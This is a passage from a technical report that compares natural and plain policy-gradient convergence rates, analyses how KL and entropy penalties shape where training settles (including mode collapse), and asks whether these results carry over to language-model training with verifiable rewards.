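With two actions and very small steps, natural gradient follows dp/dt = Δ · p(1 − p), whereas plain gradient has a second factor of p(1 − p). The table compares the time each method needs starting from p = 0.01 with Δ = 1, where time is again the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

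| Probability of the best action | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 108 |
| 99.9% | 11.5 | 560 |
| 99.9999% | 18.4 | 500,000 |

Natural gradient leaves the wrong corner faster than plain gradient because its update doesn't depend on how rare the best action is, and it doesn't slow down near the right corner. Each tenfold reduction in δ takes another 2.3 units of time, so the choice of δ in the definition of practical collapse hardly matters. With Δ = 0.5, η = 0.4 and a uniform start, natural gradient reaches δ = 0.001 in about 35 steps and δ = 0.000001 in about 70, while plain gradient needs about 2,500 and 2.5 million.

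The two columns don't share a unit of time, because η has a different effect in each update. Writing the policy as the softmax of 2θ would make plain gradient four times as fast at the same η and leave natural gradient unchanged. Raising η can also make the number of natural gradient steps arbitrarily small. With η = 10, a single step takes p from 0.01 to above 0.99. But the ratio between the two speeds depends on p whatever units we choose. At the same η, natural gradient is 1/(2p(1 − p)) times as fast as plain gradient, which is 2 times at the midpoint and about 50 times at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99.

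From the bad start (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, plain gradient with η = 0.4 took more than 7,000 steps to move away from action two. Natural gradient with the same η also favoured action two at first, but that action's probability peaked at 68% after about 19 steps. Action one became as likely as action two after 40 steps and reached 99% after 155.

A policy that starts in practical collapse on a wrong action can still stay there for a while under natural gradient. Suppose the best action has a probability of one in a million, the second-best action has nearly all the rest, and the gap is 0.1. The second-best action keeps at least 99% until ηt = 92, and the best action reaches 50% at ηt = 138. Under plain gradient, the best action reaches 50% at ηt of about 5 million.

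### Several states

In a Markov decision process, natural policy gradient adds η/(1 − γ) times each action's advantage to its logit. Plain policy gradient also multiplies the update by how often the policy visits the state, which slows learning in rarely visited states. The Fisher matrix contains the same factor, so multiplying the gradient by its inverse cancels that factor.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, from a uniform start, the suboptimality after t steps is at most

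log K / (ηt) + 1 / ((1 − γ)² · t),

where K is the number of actions. If η is at least (1 − γ)² log K, an error of ε therefore takes at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps. Neither the number of states nor the constant c, the lowest probability of an optimal action during training, appears in the bound.

The proof tracks the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the current one. By the update rule, η times the suboptimality at each step equals the fall in this divergence plus log Z, where Z is the normaliser. Over all steps, the divergence can fall by at most its starting value, which is at most log K. The log Z terms sum to at most a multiple of the total value gained, which is also bounded. The value never decreases, so the last policy is at least as good as the average one, and dividing the sum by t gives the bound.

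For γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees an error of at most 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value) after 200 steps. The corresponding guarantee for plain gradient needed at least 64 million steps with only two states. The gap is even larger on the chain that Li, Wei and colleagues constructed, where Cen and Chi state the lower bound for plain gradient with a target error of 0.15 in the worst state. The bound for natural gradient requires rewards between 0 and 1, and rescaling them to that range halves the target to 0.075. With γ = 0.97, natural gradient reaches this target within about 30,000 steps, however many states the chain has.

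The late rate is much better than 1/t. Liu and colleagues prove that natural gradient converges linearly from the first step at any constant step size, though the guaranteed factor depends on the path. With two actions worth 1 and 0, their recursion is exact:

1 − p_next = (1 − p) / (1 + p(exp(η) − 1)).

With η = 0.4, a step from p = 0.01 removes only 0.5% of the suboptimality, while a step near p = 1 removes 33%. In general, the suboptimality is eventually multiplied by about exp(−ηΔ) at each step, where Δ is the smallest loss in long-run value from a non-optimal action in any state. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, prove matching upper and lower bounds close to this rate. They also show that the policy converges, even when several policies are optimal and convergence of the value alone would allow it to keep moving among them.

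An exponential rate that depends on the gap is compatible with a gap-free 1/t bound, because the exponential decay is slow when the gap is small. Cen and Chi use this to show that the gap-free bound can't fall faster than 1/t. In a two-action bandit with reward gap Δ and a uniform start, the suboptimality of natural gradient is Δ/(1 + exp(ηtΔ)). At a given time t, this is largest when the gap is about 1.28/(ηt), where it equals about 0.28/(ηt). Plain gradient has a suboptimality of about 0.45/(ηt) at the same gap. Natural gradient is hardly better when the rewards are this close, because neither method has had time to concentrate the policy on the better action.

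Li and Wei also explain why natural gradient never brings a probability to zero in finitely many steps. They replace KL in mirror descent with other measures of distance. Each step moves some function of every probability by a finite amount, and the distance determines the function. For KL the function is the logarithm, which would have to reach minus infinity before a probability became zero. For squared Euclidean distance, which in a bandit gives the projected method described earlier, the function is the probability itself, which can reach zero in finitely many steps. For a Tsallis entropy with exponent 1/2, the function is proportional to −1/√p, and the probabilities of inferior actions fall like 1/t².

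### The slow rate belongs to the update

Plain gradient can also converge linearly if its steps grow. Liu and colleagues choose η in a bandit to be at least a constant C divided by the largest gradient component. With two actions that component is Δp(1 − p), so the smallest step this allows is η = C/(Δp(1 − p)), which raises the difference between the logits by 2C each time. With Δ = 1 and C = 1/2, this is the same update as natural gradient with η = 1. The step size is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 500 at p = 0.999.

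For a bandit with a single best action, the theorem guarantees that each step multiplies the suboptimality by at most

1 − (c/K) · C/(C + 1).

With three actions, a uniform start and C = 1, this factor is 17/18. For rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, that rate guarantees a suboptimality of 0.001 within 102 steps, whereas the 5K²/t bound for constant step sizes guarantees it only after 45,000.

The constant c remains in the bound, so adaptive steps don't remove the danger of a bad start. If C is small, adaptive steps follow the same path through the simplex as the plain gradient, but faster. From (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), the policy still passes close to the corner of action two. With several states, c can be as small as in the chain by Li and colleagues. The natural gradient changes the direction of the update as well as its length, so it avoids the detour toward action two.

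Writing the policy differently has a similar effect with a constant step size. Liu, Chen and Wei (2023), in *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient under Hadamard Parameterization*, set π(a) = θ(a)² and keep the vector θ at length 1. In a bandit, a gradient step multiplies each θ(a) by 1 + 2η(r(a) − J) and then rescales θ. Before rescaling, this multiplies each probability by the square of that factor. For small η, the square is close to exp(4η(r(a) − J)), which is the factor in the natural gradient update with step size 4η. The paper proves that the method eventually converges linearly. It is equivalent to the escort transform with m = 2 and steps that grow with the parameters, for which Mei and colleagues had proved only a 1/t bound.

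The 1/t rate comes from following the plain gradient in softmax logits with a constant step size. It can't come from the objective, because all these methods maximise the same J.

### Stopping early as a KL penalty

Consider the objective J(π) − β · KL(π‖π₀), which penalises distance from the starting policy π₀ with a coefficient β. Let π_β be the policy proportional to π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β), and let Z_β be its normaliser. Substituting π_β into the definition of KL gives, for every policy π,

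J(π) − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β · log Z_β − β · KL(π‖π_β).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π_β. So π_β is the unique maximum. It is also the formula for natural gradient after t steps, with

β = 1/(ηt).

Stopping exact natural gradient after t steps therefore gives exactly the same policy as training to convergence with this KL penalty. If the step size varies, 1/β is the sum of the step sizes. The extension from a single update to the whole run is this report's own.

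The table follows a run with η = 0.4 from the starting policy (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Steps | Equivalent β | π(1) | π(2) | Expected reward | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.865 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.131 | 0.869 | 0.913 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.752 | 0.248 | 0.975 | 1.72 |
| 250 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 2.99 |

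After 25 steps, the run has almost eliminated the worst action but has barely begun to shift probability between the other two. The KL cannot exceed log(1/0.05), or 3.00 nats, which is its value when the policy always takes action one.

Because each of these policies maximises a penalised objective, no other policy with the same KL from the start, or less, earns more reward. Early stopping thus gives the best possible reward for the distance travelled. The identity also yields a short convergence proof. The stopped policy must score at least as well on the penalised objective as the policy that always takes the best action, whose KL from the start is log(1/π₀(best)). Rearranging gives

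L(t) ≤ log(1/π₀(best)) / (ηt).

From a uniform start with three actions and η = 0.4, this is about 2.7/t, compared with the bound of 45/t for plain gradient with the same step size.

### Where the identity breaks down

With more than one state, the log-weight of an action grows at each step by η times its long-run value, which changes as the policy improves in later states. The identity still holds when the steps are very small. In each state, the log-normaliser grows at a rate equal to that state's current value. If τ is the sum of the step sizes, the total growth in an action's log-weight is therefore τ times its immediate reward, plus γ times the average log-normaliser of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, multiplied through by τ, of the problem with a KL penalty in every state and β = 1/τ. Müller and Cayci base their analysis of entropy regularisation on this correspondence.

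With steps of finite size, the match is only approximate. For the delivery robot with γ = 0.9, a uniform start and a total τ of 4, the policy with the equivalent penalty, β = 0.25, makes the correct first turn with probability 0.876. Ten natural gradient steps of 0.4 reach 0.862. A single step of 4 reaches only 0.624, because the value it uses for the first turn is based on the untrained robot's poor choices at the second junction.

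The policy with the equivalent penalty always gives the best action at least its starting probability. A run of sampled natural gradient can do much worse, because it may permanently commit to an inferior action. In that case, the formula describes neither a single run nor the average over runs.

When fewer parameters than actions set the logits, the update can't change each logit independently. Agarwal and colleagues show that natural gradient then uses a regression, weighted by the current policy, to find the parameter change that best fits the advantages, and moves in that direction. Their bound for such policies, which applies to a version that fits action values, has a term that shrinks only like 1/√t, plus terms for estimation error and for the part of the action values that the parameters can't represent.

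For example, suppose a single parameter θ sets the logits of three actions to θ, 2θ and 0, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From θ = 0, the fitted slope is 0.4, so θ rises and the policy moves towards action two. The slope shrinks to zero at about (0.057, 0.940, 0.003), where training settles. Action one's probability never exceeds one third, because its logit is always halfway between the other two. The stopping rule also changes. The policy at ηt = 3.2 is the best one in this family for β = 0.23, rather than for β = 1/3.2 = 0.31.

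In a bandit with two actions, every policy lies on the same line, so a stopped run of plain policy gradient still matches some value of β. But 1/β grows only logarithmically with time. With Δ = 1 and a uniform start, plain gradient reaches at time 506 the policy that natural gradient reaches at time 6.9.

With three or more actions, plain gradient generally leaves the path of KL-penalised optima. After 500 steps from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), the policy was about (0.006, 0.99, 0.004), with a KL of 2.93 nats from the start and an expected reward of 0.897. Natural gradient reached the same KL in 28 steps, with an expected reward of 0.937 and a probability of 38% on the best action. So stopping plain gradient early isn't generally equivalent to adding a KL penalty, although it also keeps the policy closer to its start than a longer run would.

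### How close are TRPO and PPO?

Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) in 2015 and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in 2017. Both methods limit how far the policy moves in one update. Agarwal and colleagues note that TRPO is closely related to the natural gradient when the steps are small.

The main difference is in the step size. TRPO fixes a limit on the KL between successive policies and moves as far as the limit allows. A small natural gradient step causes a KL of about ½η² times the variance of the reward under the current policy. A fixed limit m therefore corresponds to

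η ≈ √(2m / Var(r)),

which grows as the policy concentrates and the variance shrinks. (This calculation and the PPO calculations below are original here, and assume exact gradients.) With rewards of 1 and 0 and a limit of 0.01 nats, η is 0.28 at p = 0.5 and 1.42 at p = 0.99. From p = 0.01, the update passes 99% on its 20th step, and two steps later 1 − p is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The approximation is poor by then, but a limit per update really does little to slow the approach to a corner. Moving the last 1% of the probability to the best action changes the policy by only 0.01 nats, measured from the old policy.

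*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the version of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping is approximately equivalent to natural gradient and to mirror descent. The penalised objective is the same as the one that defines a mirror descent step, with the previous policy as the reference.

The equivalence holds only if PPO nearly solves that objective before it moves the reference. The KL penalty has zero gradient at the reference, so a single gradient step is the same as a step of plain policy gradient. Suppose p = 0.01, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the penalty coefficient is 1. The full mirror descent step raises the difference between the logits by 1. One inner step of size 0.4 raises it by 0.008, and 100 such steps raise it by about 0.7. PPO therefore starts as plain policy gradient and gets closer to natural gradient as it takes more inner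 steps.

The clipped version has no penalty and instead ignores a sampled action once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the direction the sample pushes it. The first step on each batch is again plain policy gradient. In this example, ten exact steps of size 0.4 change the rarer action's probability by only about 8% at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, so clipping never takes effect and progress is as slow as with plain gradient. At p = 0.5, where plain gradient is fast, clipping slows training by stopping the update after three of the ten steps.

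Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion for language-model training in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They attribute the gain in optimisation to a KL penalty whose reference moves with the policy. Clipping mainly limits the statistical error from reusing samples from an older policy.

The starting example is a bandit where the best response starts with probability at least 1/6, yet plain gradient with steps of at most 1/5 drives that probability almost to zero before raising it again. Even with exact gradients, the number of steps needed to reach an error of ε grows exponentially in 1/√ε, for ε up to 1/64. A KL penalty towards the fixed starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a small final error is also too weak to stop the initial drop. Exact natural gradient would keep the best response's probability at 1/6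 or more, and by the bound above it would reach an error of 1/64 by ηt = 115.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues analyse resetting the reference to the latest policy after each round of training, which approximates mirror descent. In their experiment with exact gradients, resetting every 100 inner steps avoided the plateau. They prove efficient convergence for policies that are linear in fixed features, including when these are trained with simplified forms of PPO and GRPO.

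Resets also weaken the penalty as a guard against collapse. In a bandit, n fully solved rounds with coefficient β multiply the starting policy by exp(nr/β), the same as one round with coefficient β/n. With β = 0.1 and a starting policy of (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the best action has a probability of 13% after one round and 99.9% after ten. The KL from the latest reference stays below 0.13 nats in every round, but the KL from the original policy rises to 2.99 nats.

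## Where does training settle under an entropy or KL penalty?

A penalty with a fixed coefficient and a fixed reference policy moves the optimum from a corner of the simplex to a point inside it. Exact training converges to that point at a linear rate. Training can still end in practical collapse, because that point may lie extremely close to a corner.

### The two optima

For the KL penalty, the identity behind the early-stopping result already gives the answer. The objective J(π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) has its maximum at

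π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z the normaliser.

An entropy bonus is a special case. Because KL from the uniform policy is a constant minus the entropy, maximising J(π) + τ · H(π), with a temperature τ, is the same as penalising that KL with coefficient τ. The reference probabilities are all equal and cancel, which leaves

π = softmax(r/τ).

With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, training settles at action probabilities of (0.43, 0.39, 0.18) when τ = 1 and (0.731, 0.269, 0.0001) when τ = 0.1. With several states, the formulas hold in each state if r(a) is replaced by the action's long-run value, including penalties.

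A corner, where the policy always picks the same action, can't be optimal. Moving a small probability ε from that action to an unused one lowers expected reward by at most ε, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and raises entropy by roughly ε · log(1/ε). For small enough ε, the entropy gain outweighs the lost reward for any entropy weight τ > 0. The two effects balance when ε is around exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the difference in reward between the two actions. The same holds for a KL penalty as long as the reference gives every action some probability.

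The penalised optimum has a lower expected reward than the best action. Comparing it with the best corner, as for early stopping, shows that the gap is at most τ log K for K actions. For the three actions at τ = 0.1, this bound is 0.11 and the actual gap is 0.027.

### Why the error shrinks by a constant factor

Mei and colleagues prove the linear rate by tracking how far the logits are from their target. Let e(a) be τθ(a) − r(a), minus the average of that quantity over all actions. At the optimum θ equals r/τ up to a constant, so every e(a) is zero. Because log π(a) differs from θ(a) only by a constant, the gradient step with an entropy bonus simplifies to

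e(a) ← e(a) − τη · π(a) · (e(a) − ē),

where ē is the average of e under the policy. For τη ≤ 1, the vector e gets shorter at every step, by at least the factor

1 − τη · min π,

where min π is the smallest probability of any action. Without the bonus, τ is zero and this factor is 1, so the argument gives nothing.

It remains to show that min π doesn't approach zero, as it does under plain policy gradient. With the penalty, the policy that training converges to gives every action some probability, and Mei and colleagues show that min π stays above a positive constant c that depends on τ, K and the size of the initial logits. The error in the penalised objective is then at most a constant times exp(−2τηc(t − 1)). Mei and colleagues extend the linear rate to several states, again provided that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

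The entropy bonus also improves the Łojasiewicz inequality. The gradient's norm is at least a constant times the square root of the remaining error, rather than a constant times the error itself. When the error is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, so the gradient stays useful for much longer.

### Faster to a nearer destination

Two actions show how slow a linear rate can be. (The two-action calculations from here on are original.) With very small steps, the difference z between the logits follows

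dz/dt = 2p(1 − p) · (Δ − τz),

with p and t as in the two-action solution without a bonus. Near the target z = Δ/τ, the remaining distance shrinks at the rate 2τp(1 − p). With Δ = 1, it halves every 1.8 units of time at τ = 1, every 260 at τ = 0.2 and every 76,000 at τ = 0.1. A smaller temperature puts the target closer to the corner, where the softmax gradient is weak, so the constant in the linear rate shrinks exponentially in Δ/τ.

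The bonus also slows the better action's progress once it leads, because the bonus then opposes the reward gradient. From a uniform start, p reaches 0.99 at t = 54 without a bonus and at about t = 85 with τ = 0.1. The linear rate describes convergence to the regularized optimum, which is easier to reach than the deterministic policy to which the 1/t rate applies.

The bonus speeds up learning when the better action is rare. Starting from p = 0.01, plain gradient takes 54 units of time to reach p = 0.5, compared with about 40 at τ = 0.1 and 13 at τ = 1. But the bonus adds only τ · log(1/p) to the reward difference, so it can't remove a severe plateau. Starting from p = 0.000001, escaping the plateau still takes about 220,000 units of time at τ = 0.1, compared with 500,000 without the bonus.

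The benefit is much larger when self-trapping causes the delay. From the policy (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), plain gradient with η = 0.4 spent more than 7,000 steps near action two. With the bonus at τ = 0.1, an approximate numerical solution shows action two peaking at about 94% and action one overtaking it after around 370 steps. The best action's probability dips only to about 2.3%, compared with 0.4% without the bonus, and recovery time depends heavily on that minimum.

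Mei and colleagues stress that these gains occur with exact gradients, where the algorithm has nothing to discover by exploring. They accept the usual explanation that entropy bonuses encourage exploration, but add that this exploration isn't guided by what the learner is still uncertain about.

### Natural gradient with an entropy bonus

The factor min π comes from the plain gradient, so natural gradient can avoid it. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, analyse an update that, for a bandit, is

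θ(a) ← (1 − ητ) · θ(a) + η · r(a).

Each natural gradient step multiplies the distance between θ and r/τ by 1 − ητ, whatever the policy is. With η = 0.4 and τ = 0.1, the distance halves every 17 steps. At the same settings, plain gradient needs about 190,000 steps for each halving near the optimum of the two-action problem. With η = 1/τ, natural gradient reaches the optimum in one step.

With several states, the values change as the policy improves, so one step is no longer enough. Cen and colleagues prove that reaching an error of ε in the penalised objective takes on the order of (1/(ητ)) · log(1/ε) steps, for step sizes up to (1 − γ)/τ. The number of steps grows at most logarithmically with the number of states. At the largest step size, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step once the policy is close to the optimum. If the action values are estimated with some error,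 the method still converges, but only to within an amount proportional to that error.

Cen and colleagues compare their result with the 1/t bound for natural gradient without a bonus, and suggest that the bonus speeds up convergence. That comparison looks less favourable to the bonus now that Liu and colleagues have proved a linear rate without one. The bonus's remaining advantage is that the user can choose the rate, ητ, in advance, whereas the rate without a bonus depends on the gap, which is usually unknown.

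### Shared parameters and continuous actions

The contraction argument needs a separate logit for every state and action. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the linear rate to policies whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features, and it allows continuous states and actions. The result is for plain policy gradient with infinitely small steps.

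They show that the KL divergence from the reference grows without limit as the weights grow, and use this instead of a bound on the smallest probability. Since the penalised objective never gets worse during training and the rewards are bounded, the weights stay bounded. The policy's probability densities then stay within fixed limits, which gives a linear convergence rate with a constant that depends on the starting weights.

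This proof assumes that the penalty grows without bound as the policy approaches a corner, which is false when the number of actions is finite. Exact collapse onto an action with reference probability 0.01 gives a KL of only 4.6, and the slope of the penalty at the corner keeps the optimum away from it. Chen and colleagues give an example with continuous actions where the penalty also stays bounded. Their features allow the logit to be highest over a third of the action range, so as the weights grow, the policy spreads over that third and its KL approaches log 3. Their conditions exclude such features, and for the same reason they exclude finite sets of actions.

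They also require the features to represent the long-run action values of every policy exactly, up to a constant in each state. The earlier example with logits θ, 2θ and 0 does not meet this requirement, because no multiple of (1, 2, 0) plus a constant gives rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1.

### Replacing the softmax and the entropy together

Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, change both the penalty and the map from logits to probabilities. For a measure of distance D between distributions, their f-softargmax turns logits θ into the policy π that maximises

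Σ π(a)θ(a) − D(π‖π_ref),

and they penalise the reward objective with the same D, multiplied by a temperature λ. If D is the KL divergence and the reference is uniform, this is the ordinary softmax with an entropy bonus. Their main alternative is a family called Tsallis divergences, with a parameter α between 0 and 1.

Under the Tsallis version, an inferior action's probability falls like a power of λ as λ shrinks, instead of exponentially in 1/λ. For two actions with Δ = 1, a uniform reference and α = 0.5, the optimum at λ = 0.1 gives the worse action a probability of 1.5%, compared with 0.005% under entropy. At λ = 0.01, the probabilities are 0.02% and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

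This matters for speed because the rate depends on the policy's smallest probabilities. The algorithm also raises any probability that falls below a set threshold, which Labbi and colleagues prove never lowers the penalised objective. The improvement over softmax comes from probabilities staying larger, not from the gradient reacting more strongly to rare actions. At a given small probability, the new map's gradient factor is proportional to π to the power 2 − α, which is smaller than the softmax's π.

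Labbi and colleagues then choose λ small enough for the final policy's value to be within ε of the best unpenalised value, and calculate how many samples their guarantee requires. With softmax and entropy, the number is exponential in 1/(ε(1 − γ)³ρ), where ρ is the smallest probability of any starting state. With a Tsallis divergence, it is polynomial. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that softmax with entropy needs exponentially many samples, and Li and colleagues' exponential lower bound is for training without a penalty. The polynomial guarantee isn't practical either, because at the best α it grows like 1/ε¹², which is a trillion at ε = 0.1, before the other factors.

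The experiments used the Tsallis version in PPO, with the temperature and step size tuned separately for each α. On DeepSea, a grid task with a single rewarding path, α = 0.7 did best on the two largest grids, averaged over 25 runs. On a pole-balancing task, values of α below 1 beat standard PPO, and the margin grew as the rewards became noisier.

### An interior optimum can be practical collapse

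The table shows the better action's probability at the optimum for two actions with Δ = 1. The last column uses a reference policy that gives this action a probability of 1%.

| Coefficient (τ or β) | Entropy bonus | KL penalty, 1% reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.996 |

All eight policies lie strictly inside the simplex, but at δ = 0.01, three of them have practically collapsed onto the better action. The KL policy at β = 1 gives 97% probability to the worse action. It is nearly collapsed because the reference policy was too.

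For two actions, the entropy-regularised optimum is practical collapse whenever

τ ≤ Δ / log((1 − δ)/δ).

This threshold is 0.22Δ for δ = 0.01 and 0.07Δ for δ = 0.000001. A KL penalty adds log((1 − q)/q) to the denominator, where q is the reference policy's probability of the better action. For q = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.11Δ. Extra inferior actions also lower the entropy threshold, because each takes a share of the probability. With a million actions that are all worse by Δ, the entropy threshold is about 0.054Δ at δ = 0.01.

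*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same KL optimum and concludes that, because every action has a nonzero probability, the penalised policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". It is right that the policy can't become exactly deterministic, even in the limit of endless training, whereas plain policy gradient can. But the proof gives no lower bound on the probabilities, so the policy can still be nearly deterministic. At τ = 0.1, a thousand draws from the two-action policy have a 96% chance of being identical.

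Sinha and colleagues write that a KL term merely opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. The thresholds support that, though the amount of tuning depends on the ratio β/Δ and on how lopsided the reference policy is.

### When the target itself has a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what a perfectly trained policy would look like under common settings. They compare two responses, y₁ and y₂, at the KL optimum. The normaliser cancels in the ratio, so

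log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

The ratio between two responses' probabilities therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, if two responses are equally likely under the reference, the one with a reward 0.1 higher becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus of the same strength has the same effect.

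When the better of two responses is rarer under the reference, which one dominates depends on β. In one of their examples, two good responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the better one is about 6.7 times rarer. The two are equally likely at β = 0.132. By the formula, the better response has more than 90% of their combined probability once β is below about 0.06. If β is far above these values, the policy returns to the reference and its low-reward responses, so the good responses aren't preserved either.

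If two responses have equal rewards, the last term is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that lowering β can't make a rare correct response more likely relative to a common correct one. With right-or-wrong rewards, if the reference gives one correct answer much more probability than the other correct answers, the target therefore does too.

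The paper's title overstates this result. When correct answers have equal reward, the KL-penalized objective preserves their relative probabilities under the reference policy. If the reference splits probability between two of them 60 to 40, so does the optimal policy. An entropy bonus alone would make them equally likely, and combining the two penalties gives a ratio in between. With equal coefficients, a reference ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1.

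GX-Chen and colleagues also consider the penalty KL(π_ref‖π), with the two policies swapped. Its optimum is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where the constant Λ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Tied responses again keep their reference ratio. They conclude that the strength of the penalty matters more for diversity than its direction. For inferior actions, though, direction matters a great deal. With two actions, Δ = 1, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the swapped penalty leaves the worse action about 5%, where the usual one leaves 0.005%.

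### Does the target explain the collapse?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* says in a 2026 abstract that the objective causes diversity to collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used", but the paper's simplest language-model experiment suggests that the algorithm matters too.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was formatted correctly. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty ended with the model giving only one of the two answers. In most of those runs the answer was 1, which had been more likely before training.

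The KL optimum keeps the model's original ratio between the two answers, so it can't explain a run that settles on 2, and it can explain a run that settles on 1 only if the model almost always gave 1 before training. Policy gradient's tendency to favor the leading action and the drift from sampling, both described earlier for ties, can explain either outcome.

A weak penalty corrects such a deviation very slowly. Suppose the reference gives each of two tied answers 50%, and noise has pushed the policy to 99% on one of them. The optimum is an even split, but with β = 0.001, the exact plain gradient shrinks the gap between the two logits by only 0.002% per unit of time. Removing the first 1% of the gap would take about 500 units of time.

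Their remedy changes the target. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) picks a good response z that is common under the reference, and gives every response y above a reward threshold the new reward

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

The correction exactly cancels the reference's preference, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. The correction is small when β is small. For example, at β = 0.01, a response a hundred times rarer than z gets an extra 0.046. In the integer task, many runs with MARA gave both answers almost equally often while still learning the format. This shows that a better target can help in practice, even though the original target doesn't account for all of the collapse.

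### Penalties that fade away

A fixed penalty lowers the reward that the trained policy achieves, so one may want to remove it later. Without the penalty, training again converges to the corner, where the policy is deterministic. Resetting the reference policy after each round of training, as in the scheme that Huang and colleagues analyse, has the same effect over many rounds.

Mei and colleagues study two ways of removing an entropy bonus in a bandit. The first is to train with a fixed τ and then switch the bonus off. The first stage brings the policy close to softmax(r/τ), where the best action is the most probable. Its probability therefore stays above 1/K during the second stage, and the 1/t guarantee is no longer weakened by a bad initial policy. The first stage needs a number of steps of order e^(1/τ) · log((τ + 1)/Δ), which favours a large τ. Since Δ is unknown, they suggest switching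 once the policy has nearly stopped changing.

The second lowers the temperature gradually, as τ_t = αΔ/log t for a constant α. The probability that softmax(r/τ_t) gives to each inferior action is then at most t^(−1/α), so for α below 1 the moving target approaches the corner faster than 1/t. To keep up with it, their update multiplies all logits by τ_t/τ_{t+1} at every step. They prove only a partial result, because their error bound also contains the term

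C · log t / exp(sum of min π over the steps so far).

This goes to zero only if the sum grows fast enough, but min π goes to zero as the policy approaches the corner. They conjecture that in some cases the error falls like log t / t^(1/α), and report simulations consistent with this rate.

The two-action case shows that the missing condition matters. With Δ = 1, α = 0.5 and a start at t = 2, the worse action's probability falls roughly like t^(−1.8) from a uniform policy, which is faster than 1/t. But the rescaling favours whichever action is more probable. If the better action starts at 1.5%, its probability falls roughly like t^(−5.7), and the gradient steps become too small to reverse the decline, so the policy converges to the worse action even though the gradients are exact. Plain policy gradient would recover from the same start within about 40 units of time.

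## Do these rates hold for language models?

The constants in these theorems give almost no information about language models, which violate several of the theorems' assumptions. The slowdown near certainty applies better because, with right-or-wrong rewards, it comes from a factor in the gradient of any policy, including one computed by a neural network.

### Where the assumptions fail

For a policy that starts uniform over K actions, Mei and colleagues bound the suboptimality after t steps by 5K²/t. If the actions are the 50,000 tokens of a vocabulary and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative for the first 12.5 billion steps. If an action is a whole response of 200 tokens, K is about 10⁹⁴⁰. A pretrained model doesn't start from a uniform policy, so the relevant bound is 5/(c²t), where c is the best response's lowest probability during training, which is unknown.

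The bound for several states is no more useful for language models. If every partial text is treated as a state, the theorem requires training to start from each one with positive probability, but language-model training starts from prompts, not partial responses. The bound also contains 1/(1 − γ)⁶, so it becomes infinite when later rewards aren't discounted (γ = 1), which is the usual choice for language models.

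Language model training breaks several assumptions behind these rates. Right-or-wrong scoring gives different responses the same reward, training estimates the gradient from samples, and optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before applying it. The difference with the widest consequences is that responses don't have separate logits. A network computes all the logits from the same weights, so an update for one response changes the probabilities of many others, including responses to other prompts.

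### What remains without separate logits

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores each response 1 if an automatic check accepts it and 0 otherwise. J is then the model's success rate on a prompt. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, write its gradient as

∇J = J(1 − J) · (g⁺ − g⁻).

Here g⁺ is the average gradient of the log probability over correct responses, and g⁻ is the same average over wrong ones. The gradient gap is the difference g⁺ − g⁻. The formula doesn't depend on how the policy turns its weights into probabilities.

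Under exact policy gradient with very small steps, J grows at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. (The consequences in the rest of this subsection are original here.) This gives

dJ/dt = J² · (1 − J)² · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖².

The factor J(1 − J) appears twice, as it does in the two-action solution, where the squared length of the gradient gap is 2. How the network represents responses affects only the squared length of the gap.

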